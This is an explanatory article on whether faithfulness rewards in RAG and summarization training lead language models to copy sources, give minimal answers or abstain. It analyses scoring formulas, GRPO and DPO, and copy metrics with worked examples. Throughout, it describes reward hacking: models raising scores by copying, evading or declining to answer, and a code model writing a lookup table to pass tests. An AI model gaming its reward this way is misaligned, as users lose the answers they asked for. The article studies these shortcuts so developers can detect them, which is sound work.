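# Does rewarding faithfulness make language models copy and abstain too much?

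## What a faithfulness reward is and how it can be satisfied cheaply

A faithfulness reward is a score developers use to train language models that answer from documents. It rises with the share of an answer's statements that the documents support, and developers hope it will make models invent less. But the score also rises when a model copies sentences from the documents or says very little, and under some scoring rules, when it declines to answer.

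### Answering from documents

Two common tasks have this form. In summarization, the model receives a document and writes a shorter version of it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to a user's question, and the model then reads the question and passages and writes an answer. Search engines that reply in prose use RAG, as do many assistants for legal or medical research. In both tasks, the source is the text that the answer should be based on.

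Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the claims in an answer, while factuality is the degree to which those claims are true in the world. An answer can easily score high on one and low on the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that reads it and says the Games were in Paris is correct but unfaithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a more ordinary example, in which a news article describes the race for London mayor without giving the year and a summary correctly adds that the election is in 2016.

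People disagree about whether the added year is a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual. Many RAG systems forbid this, because a user who asks what a contract or clinical guideline says doesn't need what the model remembers about contracts or guidelines in general. A faithful answer can still be wrong, though. Computer scientists call an answer "grounded" if it keeps to the documents supplied, even if those documents are irrelevant or wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, uses the term more strictly and calls an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it reports the case accurately.

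A large practical advantage of faithfulness as a training target is that it needs no answer key. Scoring an answer only requires comparing it with its source, so a developer can score millions of answers to questions that no expert has answered.

### The checker and the formula

A second model, the checker, compares a statement with the source and returns a probability that the source supports it. The task descends from textual entailment, an older problem in language processing of deciding whether one text follows from another. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an existing entailment classifier to score each summary as a whole. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, ran a small purpose-built checker on one sentence at a time and counted a sentence as supported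 if the probability was at least one half. When the source was long, their checker processed it in chunks and kept the highest score, so a sentence that combined facts from two distant places may not have been fully supported by any single chunk.

Scored by sentence, the reward is a fraction:

R = supported sentences ÷ all sentences in the answer

An answer scores 0.75 if the checker accepts three of its four sentences. The widely used metric documented in Ragas' *Faithfulness* scores claims instead of sentences. It divides the number of supported claims by the total, so a sentence that is only half supported earns partial credit. The document-grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores the answer as a whole and marks it inaccurate if a single informative claim lacks support.

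The fraction doesn't account for the user's question or for anything in the source that the answer left out, because its numerator and denominator count only what the model wrote. R therefore measures precision but not recall.

### How training uses the score

The most common method in recent work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the model writes several answers, often eight or more, and the checker scores them all. The algorithm then converts each score into an "advantage", which *DAPO* (2025) writes as

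advantage = (R − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An answer therefore only has to score better than the other answers to the same question, even if none of them is good. If they all score the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *FIPO* (2026) points out that every word in an answer also gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed to the result. A sound sentence in a low-scoring answer therefore becomes less probable along with the rest.

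Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers prepared in advance, so it needs no live scoring. Developers mark one of two answers to the same question as preferred and train the model to favour it over the other. If the aim is faithfulness, the preferred answer is the one with the higher R. Standard DPO does not use the size of the gap, so it treats a pair scored 1 and 0.95 the same as a pair scored 1 and 0.

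Most recipes also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Trainers subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those it had before this training. DPO has a similar restraint built into its formula. Roit and colleagues include the penalty so that their model keeps its ability to summarize while it learns to score well with an entailment classifier.

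### Five answers to one question

The penalty is meant to contain reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what the designers wanted. In one experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, a model earns reward if its repaired code passes a set of visible tests. The model can fix the bug, or it can write a lookup table of the expected outputs, which passes the visible tests but fails any others. Reward hacking does not require intent, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well.

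The equivalent for a faithfulness reward is a shortcut that raises R without making the model's own statements any more reliable. Roit and colleagues named two such shortcuts in advance, copying summaries from the article and putting less information in them. Cheng and colleagues warn that short, evasive answers can "hack" a faithfulness metric. In one of their examples, the user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the model replies in a single sentence that it is clean and renewable but has some challenges. Everything in that reply is supported. Their benchmark separately judges whether an answer addresses the request and disqualifies those that don't, but R alone doesn't include this test.

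In an invented example, a user asks, "Why is the Mill Lane footbridge closed, and when should it reopen?" The search step returns two passages.

- Passage 1: "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on 3 March. An inspection had found corrosion in two of its steel hangers."
- Passage 2: "The council ordered new hangers on 10 March. They take ten weeks to make and two weeks to fit."

| Answer | Text | Supported ÷ all | R |
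|---|---|---|---|
| A. Synthesis with one error | "The bridge is closed because two of its steel hangers have corroded. The council ordered replacements on 10 March, and making and fitting them takes twelve weeks. It should therefore reopen around the start of June. Until then, walkers can use the road bridge nearby." | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| B. Copied passage | Passage 1, word for word | 2 ÷ 2 | 1 |
| C. One safe sentence | "An inspection found corrosion." | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
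| D. Restated question | "The Mill Lane footbridge is closed." | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| E. Abstention | "The passages do not answer this question." | depends on the rule | 0 or 1 |

Answer A mentions a road bridge that appears in neither passage, and a user might walk some way to look for it. But A is also the only answer that tells the user when to expect the bridge back, and it still scores below B, C and D, none of which answers the second half of the question. D is vacuous, meaning that a checker would accept it from the question alone. A's score could fall further. Neither passage states its June date, which comes from adding twelve weeks to 10 March and assuming that work goes to plan. A strict checker could reject the sentence giving that date too, and A's score would then drop to 0.5.

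E's score depends on how the reward handles abstentions. Pham and colleagues give the checker an abstention as they would any other sentence, so the score depends on whether the checker rates it as supported by the passages. A rule based on claims can't score "I don't know" this way, because the answer contains no claims and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, so somebody has to choose a value. The sample code in Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring tools for language-model applications, returns 1.0 for an answer with no factual claims, on the grounds that a judge should not punish a system for admitting it found nothing. That is defensible for monitoring, but as a training reward it would give full marks to a model that declined every question.

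GRPO would compare the five answers as a single group. If E scores 1, the group's average is 0.95 and its standard deviation is 0.1. A receives an advantage of −2 and each of the others +0.5, so training pushes down every sentence in A, including the correct date. If E scores 0, the average falls to 0.75, which equals A's score. A then receives an advantage of zero, E about −1.9, and B, C and D about +0.65 each. Scoring abstention at 0 stops the model from learning to abstain here, but the model still learns to imitate the copied, minimal and empty answers. DPO would have a similar effect, since A loses every pair with B, C or D.

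### Why a tie is enough

The example makes the reward look slightly worse than it is, because A would also have scored 1 if it had left out the road bridge. R gives shortcuts the same score as a flawless synthesis, so the answer a model drifts towards depends on which is easiest to get right.

Copying is easy to get right if the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model wrote itself. Pham and colleagues put this as an identity. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let s_c and s_a be the rates at which the checker accepts copied sentences and the model's own. Then

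R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If s_c is larger than s_a, the model raises R each time it copies a sentence instead of writing one, even though its own sentences become no more reliable. Whether s_c is larger depends on the checker and the model, and a developer can measure it.

Shortening an answer can raise its expected R when the sentences differ in risk, because the model can keep the safe ones and drop the rest. Deleting the last sentence of A, for example, raises R from 0.75 to 1. Replacing that sentence with a true one would raise R just as much but take more effort. If a checker instead accepts each sentence with the same 90% probability, the expected R is 0.9 whether the answer has one sentence or ten. Under an all-or-nothing rule, however, each additional sentence lowers the chance of passing, even if it is as sound as the others. Four independent sentences that each pass 90% of the time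 will all pass only about 66% of the time.

The KL penalty offers limited protection against this. In theory, the optimal model under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where β is the penalty's weight, and rescales. Pham and colleagues give 0.04 as GRPO's default weight. At that value, the odds of an answer that scores 1 against one that scores 0.75 rise by a factor of roughly 500. This figure is only an illustration, because an actual run may stop far short of the limit and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale. The formula also shows that answers with the same R keep their starting odds relative to each other, which gives some protection to a model that already writes well. But the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so it restrains real improvements as well as shortcuts.

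### Two questions, and what is at stake for the reader

Whether a faithfulness reward makes models copy and abstain too much depends on whether the reward has these easy optima and whether training reaches them. The reward does have them, since B, C and D already get the highest possible score, and E does too under at least one published rule. Only experiments can show whether training reaches them. GRPO can reinforce only the answers a model produces, so if the model almost never copies or abstains at first, there is little of that behavior to reinforce. The outcome also depends on the checker's tolerance for paraphrase, the prompt, the weight of the KL penalty and the length of the run. A developer cannot determine the outcome from R alone, because R rises whether the model has become more careful or just says less.

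The harm to the reader varies. Copying does the least, and sometimes none. A lawyer may well want the exact wording of a clause, and Pham and colleagues grant that an ordinary faithfulness reward suits applications that prefer quotation. But someone who asked about the footbridge wanted the two passages put together, and answer B leaves half of that work to them. The harm from short answers is harder to notice, because a reader who has not seen the source cannot tell what is missing. A restated question wastes a little time. An abstention is right when the source lacks the answer, but here it sends the reader to search for something the system had already found.

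The loss of inferences may be the most serious, because an inference is often what the user wanted. The council never announced a reopening date, so a model that has learned to state only what is explicit in the source will not give one, even though the source contains enough information to work it out.

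## Measuring copying, and deciding how much is too much

A developer who suspects that a faithfulness reward teaches a model to copy needs to measure copying before and after training. Different measures can give very different numbers for the same sentence, because some count every word the sentence shares with the source and others count only long runs of shared words. How much copying is acceptable depends on what readers do with the answers, so none of these measures can determine it.

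### Coverage and density

*Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced coverage and density to compare how 38 news publishers summarize their own articles. Both measures are based on fragments, which are runs of words that a summary shares with its source. To find them, a program reads the summary from left to right and looks for the longest run starting at the current word that also appears in the source. It records that run as a fragment and continues from the word after the run. If a word appears nowhere in the source, the program counts it as new and moves on. A fragment can be as short as one word.

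coverage = sum of fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

density = sum of squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in a fragment copied from the source. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. If seven words of a ten-word summary come from the source, coverage is 0.7 however they are arranged, but density is 0.7 if each word is a separate fragment and 4.9 if all seven form a single fragment.

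This example reuses the footbridge from the previous section, but with a single source sentence: "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on 3 March after an inspection found corrosion in two of its steel hangers." Each of these three summaries has ten words.

| Summary | Text | Coverage | Density | Copy share | New word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on 3 March." | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 of 9 |
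| Stitched | "Corrosion in two steel hangers closed the Mill Lane footbridge." | 1 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2 of 9 |
| Rewritten | "The Mill Lane footbridge shut because two hangers had rusted." | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 6 of 9 |

The copied summary is one fragment of ten words, so its density is 100 ÷ 10 = 10. The stitched summary has fragments of three, two and five words ("corrosion in two", "steel hangers", "closed the Mill Lane footbridge"). These add up to ten words, so it has the same full coverage as the copied summary, but its density is only (9 + 4 + 25) ÷ 10 = 3.8. In the rewritten summary, only "the Mill Lane footbridge", "two" and "hangers" match the source, so coverage is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 and density is (16 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 1.8.

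A fully copied answer has a density equal to its length, so density has no fixed maximum, and long copied answers score higher than short ones. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one model whose median answer was only four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), with a median coverage of 1 and a density of 3. Another system, which reproduced long stretches of the source, had almost the same coverage but a density of 50. If density falls after training, the answers may simply have become shorter.

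### Copy share and n-grams

Pham and colleagues use a stricter count. Their copy share is the fraction of words that fall in runs of at least five words that exactly match the source. They class a sentence as copied if its copy share is at least one half, and as authored otherwise. The ρ in the previous section's formula is the share of sentences classed as copied.

The stitched summary has one match that is long enough to count, "closed the Mill Lane footbridge", so its copy share is 5 ÷ 10, just enough to classify it as copied. If the writer replaces "closed" with "shut", the longest match shrinks to four words and the copy share drops to 0. The sentence now counts as authored, although its meaning is the same and its coverage is still 0.9. Under any yes-or-no rule, a small change can flip the result like this, and a model might learn during training to stay just below the threshold for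 copying. Pham and colleagues checked for this by recounting with the threshold lowered to 0.4.

Other researchers measure the share of a text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear nowhere in the source. These are called novel n-grams. The last column of the table counts novel pairs of words. In the stitched summary these are "two steel" and "hangers closed", which occur where the writer joined two fragments.

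The n-gram overlap rate is the reverse. It slides a window of n words along the text and reports the fraction of window positions at which the words also occur in the source:

overlap rate = matching windows ÷ (m − n + 1)

Here m is the length of the text. With three-word windows, the copied, stitched and rewritten summaries score 8 ÷ 8, 4 ÷ 8 and 2 ÷ 8. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which studies copying inside models' reasoning traces, reports the rate for both three-word and ten-word windows. Three-word windows measure the total volume of copying, including short phrases that two writers might share by chance. A ten-word match almost always means transcription. With ten-word windows, the copied summary scores 1 and the other two score 0.

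### What the counts miss

All these measures compare strings of words, so a writer can avoid detection by using synonyms. The sentence "The council shut the Mill Lane bridge on 3 March following an inspection" follows the source phrase by phrase and changes three words, but its copy share is 0 because no match is longer than three words. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a close paraphrase counts as authored under their rule. A low copy share therefore doesn't show that a model has combined or condensed anything.

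Names and technical terms cause the opposite error. "The United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit" is ten words, and a lawyer would not want a model to vary it. A sentence saying that this court reversed the ruling has 13 words and a copy share of 0.77, even if the model wrote it without drawing on the source's wording. Long and colleagues found more copying in answers to biomedical questions than in answers to everyday ones, and suggest that medical terms are hard to paraphrase without losing precision. Counting only matches of at least five words excludes most short names, but it also excludes short phrases that the model did copy.

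Coverage is also less informative for long sources, because they contain most common words somewhere. When Long and colleagues told a model to base its answer strictly on the passage, without asking it to copy, coverage was still 0.55, but density was only 2.7. Much of that coverage must come from short matches, which are weak evidence of copying.

The counts also don't measure whether a sentence is true to its source. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example from a summarization model. The article reports that the world's oldest person has died and that she was born on March 5, 1898. The model wrote, "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898," which gives her date of birth as her date of death. Yet every word comes from the article, in runs of six and four, so coverage is 1, density is 5.2 and copy share is 0.6.

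### How a sentence was put together

Durmus and colleagues sort summary sentences by the way the writer or model formed them. They try four categories in order and use the first that fits:

1. **Sentence extraction:** the sentence is identical to one in the source.
2. **Span extraction:** it is an unbroken piece of one source sentence.
3. **Word extraction:** it uses some of the words of one source sentence. In their example, "Capybara Joejoe who lives in Las Vegas has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram" loses its middle and its last two words.
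4. **Perfect fusion:** it joins pieces of two or more source sentences in their original order. "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" would be a fusion if one source sentence named the animal and the next gave the number.

A sentence that fits none of these categories contains at least some rewording. The copied footbridge summary is a span extraction, and the rewritten one fits none of the categories. The stitched one is a borderline case of word extraction, because it uses only words from one source sentence but reorders them, while the published example only deletes words.

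These categories separate cases that coverage treats alike. Span extraction and perfect fusion both have full coverage, but fusion combines facts from different places, which a reader may value and a model can get wrong. The oldest-person error arose this way. A developer who finds that copying has risen can use the categories to see whether the model is copying whole sentences or building new ones from pieces of the source.

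Durmus and colleagues also show why there is no normal level of copying to aim for. They compared two collections of news summaries. In CNN/Daily Mail, where the summaries are bullet-point highlights, 51% of the word pairs in the human-written summaries were novel. In XSum, where each summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article, 85% were. One model design produced 3% novel pairs when trained on the first collection and 74% when trained on the second. These models predate 2020, and current ones learn from far more varied text, but the example shows how strongly training material can affect how much a model copies.

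The more practical reference point is the same model before faithfulness training. Pham and colleagues tested four models whose average copy shares before training ranged from 28% to 40%. They recorded a copying shortcut whenever training raised a model's copy share by more than three points on a given test set. This method detects change, but using it means accepting the starting level, which is too low for some uses.

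### The case for copying more

Long and colleagues deliberately train models to copy. They began with RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the unsupported words. Across six models answering 839 questions, those that copied more had fewer unsupported words. Six models is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a model that reuses the source's wording has fewer opportunities to change its meaning.

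Their method has a prompting stage and a training stage. The prompting stage produces answers with a lot of copying, in three ways. CP-Order has the model pick out relevant sentences and put them in a sensible order, without adding anything. CP-Link also allows transitions of up to 15 words. In CP-Refine, one copy of the model writes an answer and another reviews it for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. This continues for up to five rounds or until the answer reaches a copying score of 0.99. Coverage makes up 60% of that score, so an answer can reach 0.99 only if its coverage is above 98%, although Long and colleagues call this a soft constraint.

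Strict copying raised the faithfulness scores. With DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested, the average score rose from 74.6 when the prompt asked for ordinary answers with citations to 91.0 with CP-Order. These scores came from automatic checkers, which tend to favour copied text, so part of the gain may not be real.

Copying reduced fluency, which they measured by perplexity, or how badly a small language model predicts the text. Higher values mean less natural prose. With Mistral-7B, CP-Order answers scored 47, compared with 19 for cited answers. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the scores were 40 and 31. Adding transitions did not help Mistral-7B, whose CP-Link answers scored 53. CP-Refine avoided most of the problem, scoring 21 with Mistral-7B and 26 with DeepSeek-V3.

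In the second stage, Long and colleagues used these answers to train smaller models with DPO. For each question they collected three copied answers and three ordinary ones, discarded those that failed tests of faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency, and had a language model compare the rest in pairs. The winner became the preferred answer. When they knew the correct answer, they also attached it to the best copied response and attached wrong answers to the other copied ones. The training set contained only 365 questions with their passages, each yielding about five preference pairs. They call the resulting model CopyPasteLLM.

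FaithEval is a set of questions whose passages contradict common knowledge, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. CopyPasteLLM answered between 89.3% and 92.8% of the questions correctly, depending on which of three models was trained, and beat the best alternative by 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points.

Those gains need some qualification:

- Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval itself. Long and colleagues removed them from the test, but the model had still practised on questions of the same kind, whereas its rivals had trained on other data. On ConFiQA, a similar benchmark that they did not train on, the version built on Llama-3-8B led the best rival that had not trained on it either by five to nine points.
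- The 24.5-point gain is for Llama-3.1-8B, where the comparison included no other trained model. The other two gains, both between 12 and 13 points, are over a rival trained on 18,000 examples.
- The test asked for a single letter from a list of options. It shows that the model believes its passage over its memory, which is valuable, but readers never saw any copied prose.
- When the researchers left out the attached answers, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell almost to the level of the untrained model. Leaving out the copied responses also hurt. Copying was therefore only one of the ingredients.

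The method also helps most when the passage states the answer outright. Long and colleagues divided biomedical questions into those on which experts had agreed at once and those on which they had first disagreed. On the first group, Llama-3-8B scored 75.5% when told to rely on the passage and 86.9% after training. On the second group, training raised its score by about two points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by one. When the evidence is implicit, the passage may not contain a sentence that the model can copy to answer the question.

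More copying isn't better in itself, either. The system with a density of 50 included the expected answer in only 18% of its FaithEval responses, less than half the rate of CopyPasteLLM, whose density was about 10. Fang and colleagues likewise found that in reasoning traces, correct answers were associated with copying only the relevant evidence.

### Quotations that a program can check

*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2025) encourages copying for a different reason. If a model repeats a trusted text word for word, a program can find the match, and the reader doesn't have to check whether a paraphrase changed anything. The paper's method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to a question and measures what percentage of each answer's 25-character sequences appear in Wikipedia, so a match must be at least about four or five words long to count. DPO then trains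 the model to prefer the answer that quotes more, using pairs of similar length so that the model doesn't learn to write longer or shorter answers instead.

This raised the quoted share for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions that people had typed into Google. Answers stayed about the same length and matched the reference answers slightly better. Across all experiments, quoting rose by up to 130% relative to the original models.

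The model quotes text it memorized before this training, without retrieving any passages. The check would be easier in RAG, where the source is already available. But a match shows only that the words occur in a trusted text, not that they answer the question or that the model has joined two quotations correctly.

### The case against

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked annotators to judge answers from four commercial search engines that reply in prose. The study measured citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, and how useful the annotators found each answer. Precision and usefulness were negatively correlated (−0.96). Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest usefulness rating.

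The researchers attribute this to copying. Engines whose statements more closely resembled the cited pages also had more precise citations (correlation 0.80). For example, one question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from them, so its citations were accurate but its answer was about the wrong subject.

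This evidence is only suggestive. There were only four engines, they differed in many ways besides copying, and their average usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62. The link between resemblance and precision also disappears when Bing Chat is excluded, and among the other three engines, the one that resembled its sources least had the highest precision. In the evolution example, paraphrasing the same irrelevant pages might have served the reader just as badly.

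Copied sentences can also mislead when taken out of context. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. One article says that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, and that "that's why" an Indian army team plans to clean up. One summary left out the sentence about rubbish, so it reads as though the team is going because so many climbers fail. In another summary of the same article, two fragments together suggest that 200 climbers died while collecting rubbish, when they died trying to climb the mountain.

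The annotators found five kinds of problem, and a summary could have more than one.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
| A connection between sentences is false | 1.1% |
| A connecting word such as "but" has lost its other half | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

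Only the first and third kinds make a summary say something that does not follow from the article, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries. The others leave a summary unclear or slanted. The 30% figure is probably also too high for current language models, because most of the 16 systems in the study selected sentences or parts of sentences mechanically, whereas a language model can replace a stray "he" with a name. But rewarding exact copying discourages that repair. In the footbridge passages, "They take ten weeks to make and two weeks to fit" is useless on its own, because a reader cannot tell what "they" are. Developers also cannot rely on automatic scores to catch these cases, because only one of the five existing metrics in the study had more than a small correlation with the annotators' judgments.

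### What readers gain from quotation and from rewriting

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) makes the most direct comparison. GPT-4 first answered questions using word-for-word quotations, with as few words of its own as possible. It then rewrote each answer in three ways, so all the versions started from the same evidence. The paraphrased version kept all the information in new words. The "entailed" version could omit material and draw conclusions, but could not add anything the quotations did not support. The "abstractive" version could add claims. Thirty-one people rated the answers' usefulness and checked whether the citations supported each sentence.

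Checking a paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer than checking a quoted one. A reader checking a quotation only has to make sure it isn't taken out of context, while a reader checking a paraphrase must also compare its meaning with the source's. A separate system wrote its answers first and looked for citations afterwards. Its answers took up to three times as long to check, and their citations fully supported only 43% of sentences.

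The benefit of moving away from quotation depended on the task. For medical questions and questions that required combining several facts, readers found paraphrased answers about as useful as quoted ones, and only the entailed answers more useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers described the films and directors and left the reader to compare them, while the entailed answer began with "No". For these tasks, rewording made answers slower to check without making them more useful, and the benefit came from selecting information and drawing a conclusion. When the task was to explain something to an eight-year-old, each step away from quotation made answers more useful, including plain paraphrase.

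A model can reduce its copy share by swapping synonyms into source sentences, but for many questions this will give readers the least useful combination that Worledge and colleagues tested. However, the study's raters judged how useful an answer seemed and often lacked the knowledge to say whether it was correct, so some of them may have preferred confident prose that was wrong.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured whether readers catch mistakes. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw three passages from it, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

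| What readers saw | Time per correct judgment | Answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% |

Readers should have accepted about 70% of the answers. Readers given explanations accepted far too many and were the worst at spotting wrong answers, although they felt just as confident as the others. Readers given passages were slightly too suspicious. The differences were largest for answers that summarized or listed several points, where readers given the whole article were significantly more accurate than those given explanations.

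The study did not compare quotation and paraphrase on equal terms. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so some explanations supported wrong answers. The passages were also shown as evidence alongside an answer, not as the answer itself. Still, the study gives a reason to show readers the source's own words even when the answer is a synthesis.

### Which tasks call for which

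Quotation suits questions where the exact wording matters and the source states the answer in one place, such as the notice period in a contract or the text of a regulation. Readers usually want to check such answers, and quotation lets them do it quickly. In a survey of 200 people by Worledge and colleagues, those who had used both search engines and language models preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, mainly because they could see where the information came from. A high copy share is not a problem for these questions, and a developer might even set a minimum.

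Synthesis suits questions whose answer is spread over several passages or has to be worked out, like the footbridge's reopening date. It also suits readers who need something shorter or simpler than the source. In these cases, a rising share of copied text suggests a problem, but a falling share is an improvement only if the model is also selecting information, combining it or drawing conclusions from it.

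Medical advice belongs partly to both groups. Mistakes can cause harm, so readers need to be able to check the answer, but quoted answers can be long-winded. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, the quoting system answered a question about how often a person with diabetes should test their blood sugar with nine quotations, several of them about how to use the device. The entailed version took four sentences. A short synthesis with the supporting passages beside it is a sensible design for such cases. Irons and colleagues tested that arrangement on science articles. When an answer summarized or listed several points, readers with three passages accepted it less often than readers with the whole article. They were also somewhat less accurate, although that difference was not statistically significant. A link to the full source would therefore help if the passages leave something out.

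Quotation also helps readers only if they can see it. The quoted answers in that study had quotation marks and a citation for each quotation, so readers knew which words to look up. A faithfulness reward, as defined in the previous section, gives no credit for quotation marks, so a model can earn the full reward by copying source sentences into its own prose without marking them. The copied text is then still awkward to read but no longer easy to check. Developers can avoid this by measuring copy share separately inside and outside quotation marks, and limiting only the copying outside them.

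## Testing whether a faithfulness checker favours copied text

A developer can test whether a faithfulness reward favours copying before any training. The basic test is to take answers the model already writes, separate the sentences it copied from those it worded itself, and compare how often the checker accepts each kind. If the checker accepts copied sentences more often, the reward favours copying. Finding out why takes more work. The model's own sentences may contain more errors, or the checker may reject accurate ones because their wording differs from the source.

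### The trade-off curve

The idea comes from research on summarization. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) suspected that methods for making summaries more faithful worked mainly by making models copy more. To check this, they first had to know how faithful a model becomes through copying alone.

They used Gigaword, a collection of about four million headlines, each with the first sentence of its news article. They divided the examples into four groups by coverage, the share of a headline's words that come from the source. They then trained a separate copy of BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, on each group, without any method for improving faithfulness. Headlines averaged about eight words in every group, so differences in length can't explain the results.

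Each model wrote headlines for the same 200 articles. Three annotators judged whether the article supported each headline, and a model's faithfulness score is the average share of annotators who said yes.

| Training examples | Coverage of the model's headlines | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
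| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

The trade-off curve through these four points flattens as coverage rises. The first 10 points of extra coverage come with almost 8 more points of faithfulness, and the last 13 with only 2.5 more. Because people judged faithfulness, the curve reflects real errors and not a checker's bias. Three automatic checkers also gave higher scores to the models that copied more.

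### Effective faithfulness

Effective faithfulness is the difference between a system's faithfulness and the curve's value at the same coverage. A system above the curve is more faithful than its copying alone would make it.

Ladhak and colleagues applied this test to two earlier methods. One, Loss Truncation, drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. The other uses DAE, a checker that examines the grammatical links between words, and trains the model only on the words DAE labels as factual. The last two columns below come from linear interpolation between the four points of the curve.

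| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| Oracle | 63.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | +16.9 |

Loss Truncation and DAE both beat ordinary training by three to four points, which would count as success in a conventional comparison, but neither reaches the curve. A developer could have done about as well by training on examples with more copying.

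The Gigaword figures from Ladhak and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that most of the improvement came from copying. Loss Truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points, but its 3.4-point rise in coverage corresponds to only about 0.6 points of faithfulness along the curve. Most of the gain came from closing the gap between ordinary training and the curve, and it is unclear why ordinary training fell so far below it. With 200 headlines per system, each score has a standard error of roughly two points, so Loss Truncation and DAE may well lie on the curve. Still, neither method did better than choosing different training examples.

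The oracle shows that greater faithfulness does not require more copying. For each article, it uses the annotators' votes to select the most faithful headline with the least copying from those written by the four models. The selected headlines have 98% faithfulness at 64% coverage, so at least one model wrote a faithful headline for almost every article. The 98% is somewhat inflated because the same votes were used to select and score the headlines.

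The selector replaces the annotators with a checker. Ladhak and colleagues trained an existing checker, FactCC, further on the annotated headlines and always tested it on articles left out of that training. For each article, the selector picks the least-copied headline that passes the checker's threshold. Compared with ordinary training, coverage fell by 11.5 points and faithfulness rose slightly. The selector achieved only a small part of the oracle's gain because its checker was much less reliable than the annotators. Without the extra training, FactCC also performed poorly on these headlines. How far a system can avoid the trade-off therefore depends partly on how accurately its checker scores reworded text.

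### How much the reward pays for copying

Pham and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with current models that answer from retrieved passages. They sampled eight answers per question from four untrained models on four question sets. Averaged over the models, the checker marked authored sentences as unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the question set. The gap appeared for every model on every set and was widest where models had to write most of the answer themselves. On ELI5, which asks for simple explanations, the checker rejected 23.9% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B authored and 3.0% of those it copied.

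Two other checkers gave the same result in all but one of their 32 comparisons. In 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth's model answers, human annotators also marked errors less often in copied sentences (1.9%) than in authored ones (12.2%). The error rate fell steadily as the share of copied text rose, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

The formula from the first section converts this gap into reward. It is the average of the checker's acceptance rates for copied and authored sentences, s_c and s_a, weighted by the copied share ρ:

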